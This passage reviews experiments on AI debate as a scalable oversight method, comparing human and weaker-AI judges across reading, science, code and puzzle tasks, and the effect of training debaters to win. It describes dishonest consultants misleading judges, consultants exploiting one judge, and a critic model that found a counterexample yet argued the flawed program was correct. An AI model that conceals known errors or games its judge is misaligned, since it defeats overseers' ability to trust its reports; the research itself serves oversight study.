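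The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the round, they had the story alone, the story with quotations that the two writers had chosen, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations as well, but adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further (71.7%).

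These writers had worked separately, so neither answered the other's points. Nearly a quarter of the workers who replied to a later survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

A round of rebuttals made no difference. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. After both rounds, judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the arguments still didn't help.

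Two people rated a sample of the arguments and scored those for the right answer higher on average, so the honest writers had not argued badly. But comparing judges with and without arguments makes it hard for debate to show a benefit, because even the judges without arguments had the passages that both writers had picked out. The judges benefited from the writers' search through the story but not from their reasoning about what they had found.

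### The information-gap design

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. Their experiment is a form of sandwiching, which Michael explains in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Nobody can mark the answers to questions that are beyond every expert, but researchers can instead test whether a debate brings people who know less than an available expert up to the expert's level. Here, a person who has read the story stands in for the expert, a person who hasn't is the judge, and the researchers know the right answer.

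Fiction suits this design because judges can't know the answer in advance. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions, and decided after each round whether to continue. The researchers scored judges by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

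| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people argued, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that no judge could have scored much above 92.5%, because some questions had disputable answers. GPT-4 debated poorly, and more than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. According to Michael's talk, Khan and colleagues later found that debate also beat consultancy for human judges when better AI debaters argued.

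The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who immediately answered 50% would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions ranged from −1.16 to −1.24, so those judges would have scored higher on average by immediately answering 50%. The scoring formula penalizes confident mistakes, and judges made a fair number of them. Even when they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

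The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore reflect changes in who took part.

### A quotation or an argument

The amount of quoted text can't explain why debate did better, because judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average) than in consultancies (5.8%). Michael and colleagues had dropped questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, so judges usually had to combine several passages, and the debaters could explain how the passages fitted together.

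Which passages the judge saw mattered a great deal. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out important evidence.

The results are compatible with those of Parrish and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one, while Parrish and colleagues compared two advocates' quotations with the same quotations plus arguments. Parrish and colleagues also made this comparison in the pilot for their rebuttal study, with judges who could not yet open the story, but they used the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit. Michael and colleagues had no group of judges who saw only the quotations, so we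 can't tell how close to 84% their judges would have come with the two sides' quotations alone.

### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, which people are more likely to have strong opinions about than a science-fiction story they haven't read. The study used 121 claims, one of which was that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one randomly chosen side in consultancies. Each session had three rounds in which the judge could ask questions, and judges gave an answer before and after.

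Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The small drop in consultancies combines two large, opposite changes. The paper's breakdown implies that accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from about 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. Debate spared judges the loss caused by a dishonest consultant, but it raised their accuracy only about a third as much as an honest one did.

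Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). Debate itself helped both groups by about seven points. The gap arose because consultancy made the mainstream group worse and the sceptics slightly better. A direct test of whether the groups differed was inconclusive (p = 0.13). Most of the paper's other tests treat the sessions as independent, although each person judged several claims, so those tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

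Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence.

The debates probably gave these judges evidence more than reasoning. GPT-4o was given reference sources to cite, and two AI models both classified about two thirds of the debates as relying on conflicting evidence. No group of judges received the sources without the debate.

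Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave neither side a hidden text. Each of 192 people answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with a chatbot they knew was right most of the time. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with no replies.

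People were right 55% of the time on their own. After the conversation, accuracy was 73% for those who had read both arguments and 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time. Those who read both arguments deferred to the chatbot less, and they were more accurate than the others on the quarter of questions it got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, but it covers the cases where oversight matters most.

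### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues published the largest experiment with human judges in October 2026. It involved 507 people and ten developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second.

For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. All the false statements on a topic fit the same mistaken belief. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. The false statement would make sense to someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed. In each condition, roughly half the people began with the mistaken belief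 about their topic.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair of statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't exist. Each person chose a statement before and after either reading one debate or questioning one consultant. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them, so their answers at that point also measure the effect of reading a debate.

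| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before talking with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before talking with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is a gain of 16 points (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), the largest of the three gains from reading a debate. Across the three groups combined, 324 people's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is a better estimate of the debates' effect, and it is more secure because 58 people moved to the right answer and only 25 moved away from it.

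Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58 to 68.

### How close to chance the judges were

A person guessing between two statements is right half of the time. For the 92 people in the first row, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 67%. Their improvement is statistically significant, but their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

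These people had also started below chance, but guessing can't fully explain their improvement. If the debate had only unsettled them into guessing, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, but about half of the 38 people who began with the right answer would have given it up, and only four did. The combined group of 324 finished clearly above chance, with an interval of roughly 53% to 64%.

Judges who are right 59% of the time would still reward the false side in about 41 debates out of 100. Errors were more common among people who began with the mistaken general belief. In the debate-only condition, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among people who began with the correct belief rose less, from 62% to 70%.

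Michael and colleagues' judges did much better, at 84%, perhaps because they could rely on the quotations being genuine. In Carro and colleagues' debates about science, the two sides often contradicted each other about plain facts, and the judge could not check who was right. Michael and colleagues' judges could also ask questions, continue for as long as they thought worthwhile and learn from earlier mistakes, while Carro and colleagues' judges each read one short debate.

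Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled people in the debate-only condition with those who went on to talk with other people. After the debate, 61% of them were right, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75. This gives some support to Bowman's proposal that judges should stay undecided unless a debate fully satisfies them. But people who reported 85 or above, roughly the most confident quarter, were still wrong a quarter of the time.

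### Whether the lesson carries over

Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question people answered before the debate and 58.4% on the one they answered after it.

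Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers, because the 58.4% accuracy is almost the same as the 57.6% among people who were asked about the statement they had read about. The evidence is weak, because the final accuracy was not significantly above chance and the interval for the difference between the two groups, −15 to +13 points, is compatible with anything from complete transfer to none. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

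Any transfer here would also be simple. All the false statements on a topic depend on the same mistaken belief, so someone who learns that Concorde carried passengers can answer several questions with that one fact. It would be more impressive if people learned a way of reasoning from a debate and applied it to an unrelated topic.

### Votes and discussions

To study juries, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The group members never met. The researchers combined their answers afterwards, either by simple majority or by giving more weight to the answers of more confident members.

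| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any method in the study, but its lead over a simple majority comes from two of the 72 groups. The voters were the same people whose individual answers appear above, so the result does not separately confirm that debate works.

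Arithmetic explains most of the improvement from voting. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 63% of the time. Voting therefore made better use of what individuals had already learned, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the groups noticed anything their members had missed.

Discussion did not clearly make judges more accurate, though it gave people a chance to explain points to each other. In one condition, two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, one person exchanged short messages with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The discussions were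 short and the participants were unfamiliar with the subject, so these results are weak evidence of what a trained jury could do with more time.

### Whether the judges met an argument they could not have found

In most of these experiments, the judge lacked a fact or a passage. A person with a search engine could probably have found out about Concorde within a minute. Carro and colleagues had to tell people not to consult the internet in order to measure what they learned from the debate, so the claim that people could not have found the information alone applies only to those who aren't allowed to look it up.

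The statements also tested knowledge of events more than understanding. Many concerned what an organisation announced or what a machine achieved. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them. Recchia and colleagues' legal questions came closer to requiring reasoning, and arguments for both sides produced no clear overall gain on those questions.

Hearing from an opponent helps people resist a dishonest adviser and sometimes helps them correct a mistaken belief. We can't tell from either finding whether the judge could have found the decisive point alone, because no experiment recorded whether people like the judge could find it unaided.

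A simple first step would be to give Carro and colleagues' questions to people who read no debate but can search the web for as long as it takes to read one. If they scored well above 58.6%, debate would have surfaced nothing on those questions that people could not find in a few minutes of searching.

A fuller experiment would need questions that turn on reasoning, such as whether a medical trial supports its conclusion when its analysis contains a subtle statistical flaw. It could run like this:

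1. **Give everyone the same material.** The debaters, the judges and everyone else have the full trial report and the same tools, so no debater can win by revealing a hidden passage.
2. **Ask people to search first.** Thirty people with the same background as the judges spend half a day looking for considerations that bear on the answer. The researchers pay them for each valid one and keep the lists.
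3. **Hold the debates.** Someone who doesn't know the verdict marks the point in each transcript that seems most important.
4. **Remove that point.** New judges read either the transcript without it or the transcript without an unimportant point of the same length. With about 150 judges for each version, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 60%.
5. **Compare the point with the lists.** If none of the 30 searchers found it, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such people would find it in half a day.

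The judges would also have to show that they could check the point. The researchers could give some of them a corrupted version that sounds the same but has a false key step. If judges accepted both versions equally often, they would be responding to how the argument sounds. The same procedure would also show how often debate misleads judges, by counting the false points that no searcher had raised and that led judges to the wrong answer.

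## What weaker AI judges gain from hearing a debate

Experiments with hundreds of human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use as the judge an AI model weaker than the debaters.

### How well an AI judge stands in for a person

AI judges make much larger experiments possible. For their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models. Researchers can also adjust the gap in ability between judge and debaters by swapping one judge for another, and can show both judges the same debates so that nothing else changes.

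Researchers score the verdicts against answer keys, some of which are wrong. In Elasky and colleagues' earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. Under one task's instructions, a range of dates included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. A largely automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks.

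An AI judge may also behave differently from a person. Developers train models largely to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are less familiar with judging debates, which would make debate look less useful than it is. Their judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the transcript, and may have favoured arguments from models in their own family. An AI judge and debater trained on similar text may share concepts and blind spots that a person doesn't have. In Carro and colleagues' study, debates helped human judges, but results with weaker AI judges were mixed.

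### Debates with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues were the first to compare debate with other methods across a broad range of tasks. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds before one of four judges. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five, the judge and debaters saw the same text, and the questions covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth task used questions with images. In all three groups of tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant was assigned an answer.

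When the article was hidden, all of the four judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, were more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. But all four did best when they read the article, so debate was a poor substitute for the text. Kenton and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues on the QuALITY stories, in which judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also gained nothing from the arguments once they had the quotations.

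On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

One modest gain among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps, but the pattern makes sense. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their arguments gave that judge nothing new.

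Debate's lead over consultancy also shrank when the AI could choose which answer to defend. The consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the questions in these five tasks, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it chose wrongly as when it chose rightly. In the equivalent debates, judges caught wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. Overall, debate was about as accurate as consultancy for the strongest judge and less accurate for the weaker ones. A developer might still prefer debate for training, because a judge who believes the model's wrong answers rewards it for its mistakes.

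Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three. Debaters seemed more convincing when they could pick the most persuasive of four drafts, but the verdicts were no more accurate.

### Programs and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues tested debate only on problems the judge could see in full. They used 976 programming problems, whose solutions must pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

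One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and usually gave reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because most of the solutions were correct. Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the programming problems, so a judge who accepted everything would be right 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If a judge correctly accepts A answers, correctly rejects R and makes E mistakes, then

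macro-F1 = ½ × [2A / (2A + E) + 2R / (2R + E)].

A perfect judge scores 1. The judge who accepts everything scores only about 0.43.

The next table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts. The last column gives the change in macro-F1 when judges heard a debate instead of a consultancy.

| Debaters / judge | Judge sees only the answer | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Change in macro-F1 |
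|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 22% | 11% | 20% | 12% | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24% | 9% | 19% | 8% | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37% | 22% | 30% | 19% | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 17% | 20% | 18% | 17% | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 25% | 24% | 24% | 22% | −0.002 |

The gains for the first three pairs are statistically significant. The changes for the other two could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 0.03 for the gpt-oss pair and 0.05 for the smaller Qwen pair.

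Adding a second consultant did not help the judge in either Qwen pair. When two models each wrote and defended their own solution, the larger judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did worse. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't come just from using more computation.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge also has to check what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

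The table supports the condition about the critic's accuracy. In the three pairs that gained, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge did when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic made about as many mistakes as the judge or more. Being better at solving problems was not enough, since the larger gpt-oss model solved 68% of the programming problems and the smaller one 59%, but the larger model was less accurate at assessing solutions.

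The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts to see whether judges checked the critic's statements. In the three pairs that gained, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after hearing a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, that share was 67% when it saw only the answer and 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61% to 25%. No person checked Claude's classifications, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

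The critic's opening may explain part of the drop. In the one gpt-oss debate that the paper reproduces in full, the critic opened with only the decision "DISAGREE" without giving a reason, which left the judge nothing specific to check.

The evidence that judges have to check what the critic says is also weaker than the evidence about the critic's accuracy. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results can't show what happens when only one holds. In the pairs that gained, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a judge who always copied the critic's decision would have done roughly as well. Checking should matter more when a critic is trying to mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win, whereas developers using debate with reinforcement learning would.

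### How much the judge could have found alone

Elasky and colleagues showed the debates from the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, and also tried simpler instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and produce a specific failing input before rejecting a solution.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
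|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Simpler instructions raised the score after consultancy but hardly changed the score after debate. This change alone closed about half of the gap for the smaller judge, so that judge could have reached many of the right verdicts without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat the remaining gain of 0.073 as the better estimate for this pair. With the stronger judge and simpler instructions, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

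Instructions to be sceptical can make a judge invent faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly approved a program, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. Simpler instructions don't suit every model, however. They lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it then gave more verdicts in a format the researchers' software could not read.

### One critique and fewer wrong answers accepted

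Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. When the researchers removed the later speeches, judges in the three pairs that gained reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and their scores did not clearly change. For the larger Qwen pair, judging a stored solution with one critique cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

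Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. These errors fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. Rejections of right answers were already below 4% of verdicts and changed little.

A critic can also help by agreeing. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed grid, 21.0% of its verdicts rejected a right answer, often because it had worked out a slightly different rule. Adding the critic's opening cut that share to 0.8%. Adding the proposer's explanation instead cut it to 2.5%, but also led the judge to accept many more wrong answers.

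### An error the critic noticed and then defended

One of the programming problems shows how a debate can give the judge a counterexample. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n points whose sizes add up to s. A point's size is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

The proposer's program printed "No" if s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one. With three points, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, but when given s = 3, the program printed "Yes" and built a tree with a total of 5.

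When the judge saw only the program, it tried the examples from the problem and one other easy case, found no fault and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the resulting tree had the wrong total and rejected the program. The program passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with supplying the point that the judge checked, but the critic had officially agreed with the proposer. Its opening speech listed n = 2 and s = 2 as a successful test, although the only possible total for two points is 3. While preparing its next speech, it worked out the 2n − 1 limit and realised that this input should produce "No". It then recalled that its instructions forbade changing its position, and argued that the program was correct. The judge could read the critic's private reasoning only because it appeared in the speech. The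 judge ruled that both the proposer and the critic were wrong.

The critic therefore found a counterexample that the judge had missed, but the rules gave the critic a reason to hide it. The judge may have picked up the idea from the leaked reasoning or from the faulty test in the critic's opening. If the critic had been allowed to withdraw its agreement, it could have stated the counterexample openly.

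Something similar happened in a logic puzzle that the paper also presents as a success. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but dropped the objection because it couldn't say what should replace the copy. The judge went back to the five worked examples, concluded that each contained the input only once, and correctly rejected the answer.

### Wider gaps in ability

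A critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, but a very wide gap causes other problems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap grows. They had 13 models debate and judge questions drawn from four datasets, 20 from each, and gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. These were Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is

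p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)),

where J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters'.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots. On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning debates. In this model, success therefore falls as the gap between judge and debaters widens, mainly because weaker models are worse judges. Stronger debaters do little to mislead a judge of a given ability.

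Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the models are 400 points apart in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, but it is still barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The other three kinds of oversight they tested succeeded only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time, but a random player would almost never win in those tests, so we can learn little about debate from the comparison.

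The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation. The general ratings of the models in the debates spanned only 274 points, and the researchers assumed that the trends would continue in a straight line. They also prompted the models to debate rather than training them to win. The figure suggests that debate may stop helping when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, but a developer can't use it to determine where that happens.

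### When a point reaches the judge

A stronger model can find and state the decisive point without persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge was wrong. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this point. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made them less accurate or had no clear effect, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

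An objection is most likely to succeed when it gives the judge a small task the judge can do correctly, such as trying one input or comparing two grids. The judge's ability to do the task matters as much as how short the task is. Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in at most 1.7% of cases in the puzzle experiments, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases in the programming experiments. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can convince a judge that isn't running it. Letting the judge run the program would settle many of these disputes.

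The gain from debate also depends on how capable the judge is. For the larger Qwen pair, it nearly disappeared when the judge was as capable as the critic, and Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it. A judge between these extremes can miss an error alone but recognise it when someone points it out. Before using debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing on a sample of questions whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. The accuracy test requires known answers, so its results may not carry over to harder questions.

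## What happens when debaters are optimised harder to win

Most of the AI debaters described so far argued because a prompt told them to. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, developers also reward whichever debater wins, so both sides search harder for arguments that persuade the judge. In the numerical example with two advocates, more search helped the true side if both sides' arguments varied equally in persuasiveness, and hurt it if false arguments varied more. Several experiments have measured the effect in real models.

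### Degrees of search

Best-of-N selection is the mildest form of search. A debater writes N arguments and presents the one a second model rates most convincing. The debater doesn't change, so it can present only arguments it would sometimes have written anyway. If it would write a certain argument once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of producing it.

In self-play training, two copies of a model debate each other, the judge scores the result, and developers adjust the model to make it more likely to write the higher-scoring speeches. The next debates use the adjusted model, so a rare argument that scores well can become common.

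Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments to the model, often through self-play. By the end, the model may rely on arguments it would almost never have written at the start. It can also learn habits that help it win on every question, such as imitating the judge's language. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't carry over to the next.

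### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied best-of-N selection to debates about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per debater per round, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. A consultant could write 300 words per round.

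In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments for each turn. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which had not seen the story, chose the most persuasive one.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. The human figures come from 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers picked from 30 trainees for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. When these judges were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. Judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions.

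Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from several models to test the effect of more search. Some used best-of-N selection with different values of N, and others revised their arguments after reading critiques. Each debater played four opponents and argued both sides of every question, and the researchers rated its persuasiveness from its wins, as in chess. These ratings require no answer key, but the researchers then used one to calculate separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers.

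Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On a separate set of questions, each debater faced a copy of itself, and the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The pattern also held for judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments.

As N increased, judges became less accurate in consultancy, where they heard only one side, but more accurate in debate, where they heard both. Consultants improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true claims, which left more room to improve their defence of false ones.

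There are three reasons to doubt that the result for debate would hold under much stronger search:

- **The debaters differed in more than search.** The underlying model predicted a debater's persuasiveness better than the amount of selection did, so the trend partly compares better models with worse ones. Among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4, it is unclear whether more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.
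- **The judge could trust the quotations.** More persuasive debaters used longer quotations and more genuine ones, so selecting for persuasion partly selected for real evidence. When debaters could only argue and not quote, judges were less accurate, because the dishonest side could more easily make things up.
- **The models were reluctant liars.** They often conceded when the researchers assigned them the wrong answer. A debater trained to win would probably lose this habit.

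AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the weaker judges became clearly less accurate after that. The 2024 study of debates without hidden text found no gain from choosing the best of four drafts, which also suggests that quotations mattered to Khan and colleagues' result.

### Training a debater against itself

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the stories hidden from the judge but trained the debater. The debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B, first learned the format from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

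At each of its turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played each one out to the end of the debate and recorded the judge's average confidence in the debater's side, r. They then trained the debater to prefer speech 0 over speech 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the debater learns to prefer the first about 80% of the time. If the figures are 51% and 50%, it learns almost no preference. The usual version of this training method records only which speech did better, so it would treat both cases the same.

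After two rounds of training, the debater beat its untrained version in 82.5% of debates, and judges were four percentage points more accurate. The researchers did not use the correct answers to reward it. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but their judges became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also gave judges two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, to test what an opponent contributes. The figures are averages across debaters and consultants at different stages of training.

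| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the nine-point gap between one consultant and a debate, seven points came from hearing the case for each answer and comparing the two. At most two came from letting the debaters reply, and some of that may reflect the debaters' different training. Judges were just as accurate after a single round with no replies. These results fit poorly with the original case for debate, which relied mainly on debaters refuting lies.

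Training debaters to win improved their evidence. The final debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the untrained one, while the final consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also tended to do well with GPT-4o, which played no part in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned to exploit one particular judge.

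### Strengthening one player at a time

If replies contribute little, it may not matter whether the opponent improves. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by using best-of-N selection to strengthen each player separately. A proposer wrote a solution to a problem, a critic attacked it, and in some versions the proposer replied. The researchers measured how often the selected solution was correct, because a developer who trains with debate wants correct solutions and can discard the arguments.

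The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with hidden reasoning switched off. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, could answer only yes or no, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. They chose 28 problems, from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, that Claude solved in some but no more than 60% of its attempts. For each problem, the debaters wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, at a cost of about $500.

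Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for solution a after critique c. Perfect players would choose the solution that scores best after its most damaging critique:

maxₐ min_c J(a, c).

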